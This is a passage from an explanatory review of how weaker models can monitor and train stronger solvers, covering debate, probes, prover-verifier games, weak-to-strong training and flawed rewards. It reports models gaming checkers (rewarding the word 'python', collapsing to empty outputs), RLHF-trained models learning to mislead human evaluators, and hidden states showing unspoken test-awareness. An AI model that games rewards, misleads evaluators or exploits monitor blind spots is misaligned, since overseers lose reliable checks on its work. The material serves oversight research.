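TV, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between detection rate and false alarm rate that any monitor could achieve from the same text. If the text contains no evidence, TV is zero and no instruction can help. Xu confirmed this with leaked values that looked just like legitimate ones, where monitors stayed at chance even with the extra sentence. When evidence is present, a monitor can fall short because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it or doesn't use the knowledge it has. An instruction helps only with the second problem. In the primes problem described earlier, "check every case" might have led Qwen2.5-72B to notice the case that GPT-4o had missed, but no such reminder would help a monitor notice that a solver has misquoted a theorem the monitor never learned.

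Monitors also need evidence to apply their instructions to. Xu gave monitors a second run of the same request, made after changing the other customer's data, so that they could compare the replies. Balanced accuracy was 65.8% with the second run alone and 90.0% when monitors also had an explicit rule for comparing the runs. It was 50.4% when monitors had the rule but had to imagine the second run. In reasoning, the closest equivalent to the second run is an independent solution to compare with the solver's, but a weak monitor often can't produce one.

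None of these tests involved false steps in an argument, and a rule that helps with one task may make a monitor worse at another. The comparison rule lowered GPT-4o's score from 99% to 89% when the task was to detect whether a model had simply agreed with the user. An operator should therefore test a new instruction on labelled errors from the solver and also count the false alarms.

### Making the solution easier to follow

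A developer who controls the solver's training can try to make its solutions easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems. A larger model, the prover, wrote solutions for a smaller one, the verifier. Each round of training had two steps:

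1. The verifier learned to predict which solutions were correct, from a balanced mixture of work by earlier versions of the prover.
2. The prover received instructions to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". In the helpful role it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that the verifier found convincing.

The sneaky solutions made the verifier harder to fool in the next round. The researchers knew the right answers and always rewarded the helpful prover more for a correct solution than for a wrong one, however persuasive. Otherwise, the prover could have learned to write persuasive solutions instead of correct ones.

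Over the rounds of training, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though only a small model had checked solutions during training. They became worse at judging the sneaky ones. The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer, a loss in accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". People found the more accurate model's solutions difficult to evaluate, so training for correct answers alone may be one reason capable solvers are hard to check.

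This approach is mainly of historical interest to someone monitoring a current solver. Grade-school problems are far too easy for current solvers, and solutions written to deceive a verifier don't represent honest mistakes. Most operators also can't retrain their solver, but they may be able to choose one whose reasoning is easier to follow.

Roytburg and colleagues developed a way to measure this. They took solutions that had reached the right answer, cut them off at various points, and asked small models to finish them. If a small model often succeeds when given only the first part of a solution, the steps in that part must have been useful to it. Averaging its success over all the cut-off points gives a score they call first-order transfer utility. They calculated it for 12 open solvers from more than 84,000 pieces of reasoning.

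GPT-OSS-120B solved the most problems (81%) but ranked eleventh of the 12 solvers on transfer utility. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which both write at length, each solved 70% and ranked first and third. Across the solvers, transfer utility correlated positively with reasoning length (0.68) and negatively, though more weakly, with accuracy (−0.39). Training for short, efficient reasoning may remove steps that a weak reader needs but a strong model can fill in for itself.

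On competition mathematics, Phi-3-Mini caught a larger share of the natural errors made by solvers with higher transfer utility (correlation 0.71). On graduate-level science questions, the apparent benefit disappeared after the researchers controlled for length. They suggest that the small monitors lacked the facts they needed, which clearer exposition would not have supplied.

Sometimes an operator could accept a slightly weaker solver in return for work that is easier to check. GPT-OSS-20B solved 76% of the problems, only five percentage points less than the larger GPT-OSS model. Phi-3-Mini was better at finding the 20B model's natural errors in mathematics, with an F1 of 0.63 compared with 0.47 for the larger model's errors. Roytburg and colleagues compared existing solvers without changing how any of them wrote, so their results don't show whether telling a solver to spell out more steps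 would raise the detection rate.

### Asking another model for objections

A weak monitor may be unable to find an error in a long solution but still able to check one specific objection. Debate uses this idea by having two copies of a strong model argue in front of a weaker judge. Early results were mixed. Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weaker language models judge debates on many kinds of task. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *Confirmation bias* that debate in that study did not easily outperform a simpler arrangement, in which one strong model picks an answer and argues for it.

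*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) tested debate with newer models on competitive programming problems (CodeContests+) and visual logic puzzles (ARC-AGI-2). One copy of the strong model, the proposer, wrote an answer and defended it. Another copy, the critic, decided independently whether the answer was right and explained why. The judge then gave a verdict. In the comparison condition, consultancy, the judge heard only from the proposer. The last column of the table gives the difference in macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognizing correct and incorrect answers.

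| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Problems solved (proposer, judge) | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points |

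The first three gains are statistically significant. The judge mainly became better at rejecting wrong answers with the Gemini and Qwen3.5-122B pairs, and at accepting correct ones with the Claude pair.

One programming problem shows how a good objection works. The task was to build a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The proposer's program rejected only values of s below n. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs, found nothing wrong and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which occurs when every other node hangs directly from the root. With three nodes, the total must be at least 5, so the program should reject s = 3, but it does not. The judge changed its verdict after confirming the formula and tracing that one case, without having to work out for itself where the program might fail.

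The same approach failed with gpt-oss-20B on another program, which gave the wrong output when n was 0. The critic identified that case, but the judge's table of checks wrongly stated that the program had a special rule for n = 0, and the judge confidently dismissed the critic's correct objection.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that separated the successful pairings from the others. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. The researchers measured how often judges did real checking when their verdict was correct. gpt-oss-20B did so 67% of the time when it saw only the answer, but 16% of the time when it also saw a critic's opening statement. For Qwen3-4B the rate fell from 61% to 25%, so a critic can make a weak judge less careful. In the three successful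 pairings, the rate with the opening statement was at least 97%.

This is the most relevant evidence on helping monitors check strong solvers, because the wrong answers were the solvers' own mistakes. The two smallest judges gained nothing, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to use a very small monitor. But there were only five pairings, and the gains are measured against a judge that heard an argument for only one side. An ordinary monitor sees the solution without an argument in its favour, so a critic might help it less than these figures suggest.

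The results also depended on the prompt. The original prompt for judging code encouraged the judge to be sceptical, which greatly increased false alarms without a matching fall in missed errors. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the Qwen3.5-122B pairing was smaller but still significant.

In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the critic's opening statement did as well as those who saw the full debate, and they reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases. An operator can therefore ask for one critique and skip the rebuttals. But the critic is as large as the solver, so using one gives up much of the saving from a small monitor. The critic is also no more trustworthy than the solver, which is another reason for the judge to verify what it says. In all five pairings, the critic was a copy of the solver, and a copy will tend to miss the solver's self-consistent errors.

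### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

An assisted monitor can look effective while hardly checking anything. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' experiment, in which people outperformed the chat assistant they were using. On questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the assistant were significantly less likely to answer correctly. This suggests that much of the benefit came from people giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the assistant's.

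Suppose an assistant answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, including 30% of those the assistant gets wrong. The person corrects 9 of the 30 errors, raising the pair's score to 79. Now suppose a better assistant gets 95 right, and the person knows nothing about the 5 questions it gets wrong. The person accepts all five errors, so the detection rate falls from 30% to zero, even though the person is no less knowledgeable or careful. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) conclude in the published version of *Confirmation Bias* that the strategy stops providing meaningful oversight as models become more capable.

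They also ran an experiment in which this strategy would help little. They gave 192 people questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, most of which the participants could not answer unaided. Each question had two options, and the model was right on three of the four questions each person saw. After talking to the model, people were right 71% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by accepting all its answers.

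Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. This did not significantly improve their accuracy overall, but in an exploratory analysis, these participants were more accurate when the model was wrong. In a second experiment, people became more confident in the system's answers after researching online, even when those answers were incorrect.

The experiments tested simple forms of help with people, so they don't show that more elaborate protocols will fail. But a language model would have the same weakness if it tried to solve each problem and accepted any solution it couldn't assess. A fair test of any aid therefore has to include problems the monitor can't solve and compare the monitor with a baseline that always accepts the solver's answer.

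### Reading the solver's internal activity

The solver's network may contain signs of an error that are missing from its text. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, whose main scores appeared earlier, describes a simple way to look for them:

1. The solver answers 100 mathematics problems, and the researchers mark each answer right or wrong.
2. They record the solver's hidden state at the last token of each solution.
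3. They train a probe, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of error.
4. They repeat this for several layers of the network and keep the layer that works best.

The paper's measure, AUROC, is the AUC used earlier, where 0.5 is chance. For five Qwen2.5 models the results were as follows.

| Solver | Problems solved | AUC on the 100 training problems | AUC on 200 new problems |
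|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 0.918 | 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 0.669 | 0.737 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 0.762 | Not given |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33% | 0.977 | Not given |

The figures for the training problems come from cross-validation, in which the researchers repeatedly train the probe on four fifths of the problems and test it on the rest. The 1.5B result shows how far such a score can fall on new problems. The 72B model's score of 0.977 has not been confirmed on new problems. This model also solved oddly few problems, only about half as many as the 7B and 14B models. Many of its failures may have been unusual ones, such as unfinished answers, that a probe could easily recognize.

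The evidence is stronger for the 3B model. On new problems, the probe far outperformed both comparing five attempts for agreement (0.823) and asking the model how confident it was (0.674). The model's stated confidence was nearly as high for wrong solutions (4.55 out of 5) as for correct ones (4.87). A probe that read only the hidden state after the first step scored 0.787, while a classifier that counted the words in that step scored 0.590. The paper treats this difference as evidence that the model conceals what it knows, but a word counter can't follow an argument, so a competent monitor might have found more in the same text.

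The paper describes the signal as "diagnostic, not causal", meaning it can indicate an error but changing it does not fix the reasoning. Trying to remove the signal from the hidden states while the model was writing raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points and sometimes lowered it. Asking the model to revise its answers lowered accuracy by 3 points. Mixing hidden states from a correct solution into a new attempt did much more damage. With an equal mixture, the 3B model's accuracy dropped from 65% to zero because its output became incoherent.

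The probe was also poor at choosing among several attempts at one problem. With 12 attempts, its choice was right 62% of the time for the 3B model and 70% for the 7B model, whereas the most common answer was right 75% of the time for both. Part of the probe's success may therefore come from recognizing problems that are hard for the solver. That is still useful for deciding which solutions a person should review, but less so for deciding which of two attempts contains the error.

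A probe is small enough to add almost no computation, and it could give a small monitor a hint that isn't in the text. Like the probes described earlier, it has to be trained with labelled errors and access to the solver's internal computations, so outside users of closed models can't train one. The solvers in this study are also far weaker than current ones, and a probe on a strong solver would have to be tested separately on new problems.

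Developers with full access to their models have begun using more ambitious tools that turn a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Lindsey also describes growing concern at Anthropic that written reasoning will become less informative as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

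*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. One model converts a hidden state into a written description, and a second model tries to reconstruct the hidden state from the description alone. Training the two together rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original state. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, and the researchers checked important findings by other methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model's hidden states encoded a belief that it was being tested, but its output did not mention this.

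A small monitor could read these descriptions as easily as any other text, but producing them takes a lot of compute because both parts of the tool start as copies of the model under study. The audit also concerned unspoken beliefs about the situation rather than false steps in a proof. If a solver believes a false theorem, an accurate description of its internal activity may just repeat the theorem.

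### Checks that need no judgement

A program can settle some claims. If the solution is a program, the operator can run it on test inputs. If it is a formal proof, a proof checker such as Lean can confirm that each step follows from the rules of logic. Persuasive writing doesn't make a wrong solution more likely to pass these checks, and a weak model can run them as well as a strong one.

Such a check can make up for a large difference in capability. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* that Llama-3.1-8B can match Llama-3.1-70B, and even GPT-4o, on two mathematics benchmarks if it makes repeated attempts and a perfect checker picks out a correct one.

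Few real checks are perfect. A program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried, as many of GPT-4o's did on HumanEval. A proof checker is much stricter, but it applies only to formal proofs, and Lean can't process every mathematical argument. It also doesn't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original question. In the primes problem, a solver might have left out the case where both people choose 2 when formalizing the question. The checker would then accept a valid proof of the wrong probability. Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the question, which is usually much less work than checking the whole proof.

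Many important tasks have no such check. Elasky and colleagues chose code and logic puzzles because a program could mark the answers, but in the long term they are interested in work such as research proposals and experimental plans. A program can recalculate a proposal's figures but can't tell whether the researchers have overlooked another explanation for the result.

An operator can still use programs to check what programs can verify and leave the rest to the monitor. The combination will catch more errors, but the monitor's own detection rate may look worse because the programs will already have removed many of the errors that were easiest to find. The gain will also be smaller for strong solvers if, as Cui and colleagues' results suggest, relatively few of their errors are arithmetic mistakes.

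### Combining several weak monitors

The previous section showed that extra monitors add little if they miss the same errors. They can also do harm if a poor monitor's vote counts as much as a good one's. Weaver, a system by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, gives better monitors more weight. In their main experiments, Llama-3.3-70B made repeated attempts at each problem, and up to 33 monitors with 7 to 72 billion parameters scored every attempt. Weaver converts the scores into yes-or-no votes, discards monitors that seem uninformative, estimates the accuracy of the rest, and chooses the attempt most likely to be correct.

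The hard part is estimating accuracy without an answer key. Weaver uses correct answers for only about 1% of the problems, mainly to estimate how often the solver is right. It infers the monitors' accuracy from how often they agree. Two good monitors usually agree because both are right, whereas a monitor that guesses agrees with any other about half the time.

A simplified case shows the calculation. Suppose each monitor is equally accurate on right and wrong solutions, is better than chance, and makes its mistakes independently of the others. Let b be twice a monitor's accuracy minus 1, and let c₁₂ be twice the share of solutions on which monitors 1 and 2 agree, minus 1. Then c₁₂ = b₁b₂, and with three monitors

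b₁² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃.

Suppose monitors 1 and 2 agree on 74% of solutions, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 56%. The values of c are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12, so b₁² is 0.64, b₁ is 0.8, and monitor 1 is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for monitor 2 and 60% for monitor 3.

The best weight for a monitor with accuracy α is log(α / (1 − α)), which gives weights of about 2.2, 1.4 and 0.4 here. If monitor 1 rejects a solution and the other two accept it, the weighted vote rejects it, whereas a simple majority vote would accept it.

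Shared mistakes can reverse these estimates. Suppose the monitors' true accuracies stay the same, but monitors 2 and 3 share some misconceptions and so agree on 62% of solutions instead of 56%. The formula now puts monitor 1's accuracy at 78% and monitor 2's at 92%, so monitor 2 can outvote the other two even though it is less accurate than monitor 1. Weaver's statistical model also assumes independence, but capable models often share mistakes. An operator who combines monitors this way should check the estimated accuracies against a sample of trusted labels.

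In the published results, Llama-3.3-70B nevertheless reached an average accuracy of 87.7% on several mathematics and reasoning tasks when Weaver chose among its attempts, compared with 86.7% for OpenAI's o3-mini. Weaver also did better than picking the most common answer or taking an unweighted average of the monitors' scores. Running dozens of monitors takes a lot of computing, so the researchers trained a single model with only 400 million parameters to reproduce the combined score. It kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and reduced the computing needed for checking by up to 99.97%.

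These figures measure how well Weaver picks the best of several attempts, which is easier than judging one solution. If nine attempts are wrong and one is right, the monitors only have to rank the right one highest. If all ten are wrong, the system still submits one of them. The solver was no larger than the biggest monitors, so the results don't show that a group of weak monitors can catch a much stronger solver's errors. Weaver's score is an estimated probability that a solution is correct, so an operator could use it to flag individual solutions after measuring the detection and false alarm rates at the chosen threshold.

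## Training a larger model on a smaller model's judgements

Unlike filtering, training the solver on the monitor's judgements affects how it handles problems the monitor never checks. A capable solver may learn what the judgements were meant to teach without adopting the monitor's mistakes, or it may learn to repeat them.

### Learning from a weaker model's labels

OpenAI researchers introduced the idea of weak-to-strong generalization in 2023. They wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a weak model as a stand-in for the people. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe three steps:

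1. They trained a small model on correct labels, then had it label new examples, some of them wrongly.
2. They trained a larger model on the small model's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could do.

Their main measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor's accuracy).

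Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the copy trained on correct labels 90%. The student has recovered 15 of the 30 points, so the PGR is 50%. It would be zero if the student only matched its supervisor.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The table shows the results of plain training on the weak labels.

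| Task | What the model had to do | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Choose between two labels, for example on ethics or common sense | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Find the best first move | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the two models were close |
| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | Predict which of two replies a person preferred | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

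Burns and colleagues suggest that students can surpass their supervisors because pretraining has already taught the students much of what a task requires, so the supervisors' labels only have to indicate which task to do.

Two changes to the training helped in some cases. One encouraged the student to keep its own confident answers when they conflicted with the labels. On the language datasets, with the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The other first trained two models of intermediate size, each on labels from the model before it, much like the chains of supervisors described earlier. The student then learned from the second model's labels. This helped in chess, but only slightly on the language datasets and not at all in reward modelling.

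All three tasks had trusted labels, which the researchers used to train the supervisors and score the students. They could therefore show that a student can surpass its supervisor, but a developer without such labels could not tell whether a student had done so. Each task also called for a single label or move, not a long argument.

Burns and colleagues add two caveats about their analogy with human supervision. First, weak models' errors may differ from those of future human supervisors, and a model that has read a lot of human writing may find human errors easier to imitate. Second, pretraining text contains many examples of people doing these tasks well, which may have made the students' abilities unusually easy to bring out. The first caveat matters less when the supervisor really is a small model, but the second still applies.

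### When the student copies the supervisor's mistakes

Wrong labels do more harm when they follow a pattern. Suppose a supervisor mislabels 20% of proofs. If its mistakes are random, it still labels each kind of proof correctly four times out of five, and a student that learns the usual label for each kind will label every proof correctly. But if the mislabeled 20% are all the proofs that misquote a certain theorem, and the supervisor accepts every one, the student can learn to accept them too.

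Burns and colleagues found signs of such copying. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it had seen every example once. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on the language datasets, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

More encouragingly, larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did. In further tests, students performed better when the errors were harder to imitate. These results give some reason to think a strong student can avoid learning a weak model's slips, but less reason to expect it to avoid learning a misconception that both models share.

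A developer can also discard doubtful labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to predict from the supervisor's hidden states whether each label is correct, then trains the student only on the labels the network predicts are correct. Training such a network requires some evidence of which labels are correct.

### How missed errors weaken a reward

Suppose a developer trains the solver by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the monitor accepts a solution and 0 if the monitor flags it. The table uses solvers A and B from the earlier calculations.

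| | Solver A | Solver B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reward for a correct solution | 90% | 95% |
| Chance of reward for a wrong solution | 32% | 83% |
| Difference | 58 points | 12 points |

A correct solution from solver A is 58 percentage points more likely to be rewarded than a wrong one. For solver B the gap is only 12 points, and a wrong solution receives on average 87% as much reward as a correct one. This gap equals the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, and it also determines whether filtering helps.

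Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does to learning under a popular method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The solver writes several solutions to one problem. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If q is the share of solutions that the monitor accepts, the average adjusted reward for a correct solution exceeds that for a wrong one by

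(d − f) / √(q(1 − q)),

where d is the detection rate and f the false alarm rate.

For solver A this is 1.23, compared with 2.04 for a perfect monitor. For solver B it is 0.48, compared with 2.80. The monitor therefore provides about 60% of the ideal signal for A and 17% for B. Many groups also provide no signal, because every solution in them gets the same reward. If all problems were equally hard for solver B, the monitor would accept every solution in 57% of groups of eight.

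In Rad and colleagues' mathematical model, a weak signal slows learning, but wrong solutions still eventually disappear as long as d is greater than f. If the two are equal, the solver learns nothing, and if d is smaller, it gets steadily worse. Their equation implies that reducing solver B's error rate on a problem from 15% to 1% takes about 12 times as many updates as with a perfect monitor. The solver must also be right occasionally to begin with, or there are no correct solutions to reward.

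Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs while randomly corrupting the rewards. As predicted, accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of d − f. But missed errors did more harm than false alarms. *Checking the Checkers* notes that with d − f fixed at 0.3, the model scored 14.6 when most of the corruption was missed errors and 16.0 when most of it was false alarms, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. A monitor of a strong solver mostly makes the more harmful mistake, which is missing errors.

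Some models tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. According to the same survey, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a set of competition mathematics problems after researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, versus 75.9% with correct rewards, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%. In a separate experiment that used models as verifiers, learning levelled off at a best reward of 0.70 with a 4B verifier and reached 0.87 with a 30B one.

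### Errors that a solver can learn to exploit

The prediction that errors will eventually disappear assumes that the monitor is equally likely to miss any of them. If it always misses one kind, the average conceals the danger. Suppose solver B makes two kinds of error:

| | Share of errors | Chance of reward | Advantage of a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 20% | 15% | 80 points |
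| Convincing errors | 80% | 100% | −5 points |
| All errors | 100% | 83% | 12 points |

A convincing error receives slightly more reward on average than correct work, because the monitor sometimes rejects correct work. Solver B's accuracy could rise at first, as the obvious errors disappeared, and then fall as convincing errors replaced correct solutions. The monitor would accept a growing share of Solver B's work throughout, so to the developer it would seem to keep improving.

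*Checking the Checkers* shows how badly training with a flawed checker can go. In one experiment, a checker for arithmetic also rewarded any response containing the word "python". The trained model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. When the word earned the reward only half the time, exploiting it was not worthwhile, and the model did not learn to do so. In another experiment, a model rewarded by a language-model judge ended up writing little more than the heading "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. With a third judge, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

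Such failures are easy to notice. A solver that learned to make one persuasive mathematical mistake would be much harder to catch. The survey found no direct measurements of how the errors a verifier misses change as a solver trains on the verifier's judgements.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training that rewarded programs for passing ordinary but incomplete tests. The share of rewards that went to programs with false passes did not grow during training in any of three model families, and in one it shrank. But close to half of the wrongly given rewards went to programs with real bugs, and these were concentrated on tasks that could be identified in advance. Unlike a fixed set of tests, a monitor that reads arguments can be persuaded, so the result may be too optimistic for such a monitor.

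### Training on human approval

A similar problem can arise when people do the checking. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then reward the solver according to those predictions. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers more convincing.

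One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for the choice, and the other was to write programs. The researchers used two reward models for the story questions, one trained on ratings of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

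People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program, which they could run on their own test cases. The table gives their detection rates only for questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Training | Detection rate before | Detection rate after | Change in answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
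| Stories, specialized reward model | 59.0% | 34.9% | +6.0 points |
| Stories, general reward model | 53.3% | 29.8% | +9.4 points |
| Programming | 70.4% | 52.1% | +14.3 points |

The models hardly became more accurate in any of the three cases. Before training, their wrong arguments often contradicted themselves, sometimes defending one option and then the other. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent, and the evidence they invented was more believable. The programs became harder to read, and incorrect programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote. As a control, the researchers also trained models on rewards for correct answers. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people much less often.

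Later work has weakened these results as evidence about ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code for the story task. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the program cut them so short that, they estimated, the solver could not have worked out the answer in 86–88% of examples. The reward model didn't see the story, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded right.

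Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the whole story and used the newer Llama 3.1 with written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the story text again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. Missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn the task, but does not by itself explain the original pattern. They repeated only one of the three experiments and did not retest human evaluators. They would be surprised if truncation explained most of the effect in programming, where it affected about a third of the problems.

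In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers argue that withholding the story from the reward model was realistic, because people with little time can't check a long document either. This is true of some supervision, but their original paper presented the setup as standard practice and did not mention the missing text. The experiments are best read as showing what can happen when correct answers and merely plausible ones earn the same reward. Solver B's monitor is much closer to this than solver A's, though not quite that bad.

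### Confident mistakes in the weak model's blind spots

A student model can also go wrong where its teacher has no clear preference. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) trained weak Llama models on pairs of replies in which people had marked the better one. The weak models relabelled new pairs, and stronger Llama models learned from those labels. The researchers then compared the strong models' preferences with human choices on a third set of pairs.

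Osooli and colleagues score a model's confidence from 0 to 1, where 1 means a strong preference for the reply that people chose and 0.5 means no preference. An error falls in a blind spot if the strong model scores below 0.25 while the weak model scores between 0.25 and 0.75. The strong model is then confidently wrong where the weak model could give no useful guidance. They call this "blind-spot deception", although their definition does not require evidence of intent.

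They tried four combinations of training methods on two datasets mainly about harmful replies. In the table, "imitation" means training on the preferred replies, and "reinforcement" means training against a reward model. The figures are the share of the strong model's errors that fell in a blind spot.

| Weak model's training | Strong model's training | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Imitation | 0.2% | 2.3% |
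| Imitation | Reinforcement | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| Reinforcement | Imitation | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Reinforcement | Reinforcement | 45.7% | 7.3% |

When the weak model's training was held fixed, reinforcement always produced a larger share of blind-spot errors than imitation. But the worst combination differed between the datasets, so the weak model's training mattered too.

The researchers wanted a warning sign that average accuracy would not reveal. They started from a limit on the strong model's squared error:

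strong model's error ≤ (√(weak model's error) + √(disagreement between the models))².

They then split the disagreement into the difference between the models' average scores, the variance (spread) of each model's scores, and the covariance, which measures how much their scores move together. The limit helps little in deciding whether to trust a student, because it is never lower than the weak model's own error. For example, if the weak model's error is 0.04 and the disagreement is 0.01, the limit is 0.09.

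The variance of the strong model's scores was the best warning sign. Its rank correlation with the share of blind-spot errors was 0.929 across the eight results, and 0.893 without the 45.7% case. Part of this relationship follows from the definitions, since a model can be confidently wrong only if its scores spread well away from 0.5. A score of 0.25 is more than two standard deviations below 0.5 in the first row of the table, for PKU-SafeRLHF, but less than one standard deviation below it in the 45.7% case.

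Osooli and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory because it covers only eight results from one model family. It also measures agreement with human preferences, not whether a chain of reasoning is correct. A developer could reasonably treat a sudden spread in the student's confidence as a reason to check more of its work, but the study does not show that reducing the spread would prevent errors.

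### Imitating a weaker model's reasoning

Some of the more hopeful results come from training the student on worked solutions, which contain far more information than a verdict. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, had small models write long solutions to mathematics problems and trained larger models to imitate those solutions, a method they call W2SR. The table shows the results on competition mathematics for a 7B student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

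| Training | 0.5B teacher | 1.5B teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher alone | 32.2% | 59.0% |
| Student before training | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| Student trained on all the teacher's solutions | 52.0% | 71.2% |
| Student trained only on solutions with correct answers | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| Student trained by reinforcement learning on known answers | 80.2% | 80.2% |

With the 1.5B teacher, the student improved by 11 points even when the wrong solutions were left in its training data. When trained only on solutions with wrong answers, it improved by 10 points, to 70.2%. Such solutions can still contain many sound steps and show how to set out a long argument. Teachers trained to reason at length were more useful than larger teachers without that training. A 32B teacher without it brought the student to only 67.2%.

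Yuan and colleagues report that weak supervision recovered up to about 94% of the gain from reinforcement learning in this setting. That figure depends on discarding every solution whose answer did not match the answer key. Without this filter, supervision from the 1.5B teacher recovered 58% of the gain.

Their measure can also make harmful training look useful, because it measures improvement over the teacher's accuracy rather than the untrained student's. The unfiltered 0.5B teacher scores 41%, even though it lowered the student's accuracy by 8 points. The untrained student would have scored 58% on the same measure.

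The unfiltered version of W2SR needs only the teacher's solutions, so it can be used without an answer key. But the teachers had learned to reason through reinforcement learning that rewarded them for reaching known answers. The results therefore suggest that a small model can pass on a way of reasoning to a larger one, but not that it can teach a subject in which nobody has ever checked the answers. The student's score on graduate-level science questions rose from 14% to 32% after it learned from unfiltered mathematics solutions. However, guessing among four options would score about 25%, so part of the gain may have come from learning to present its answers properly.

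Such training may also make a later, unreliable reward less harmful. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning with scarce or noisy rewards works when a model's written reasoning already supports its answers. Models whose reasoning did not support their answers quickly earned high rewards by memorizing answers, and did not improve on new problems. They did improve when first trained on explicit reasoning. If the training reward has levelled off and results on new problems are still flat, more of the same training is therefore unlikely to help.

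### Letting the weaker model suggest a revision

A weak model that can't tell whether a solution is correct may still be able to suggest something worth checking, such as a missing condition or a boundary case. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the weak model comments on the strong model's answer, and the strong model decides how to revise it. This reverses the arrangement described earlier, in which a strong critic helps a weak judge.

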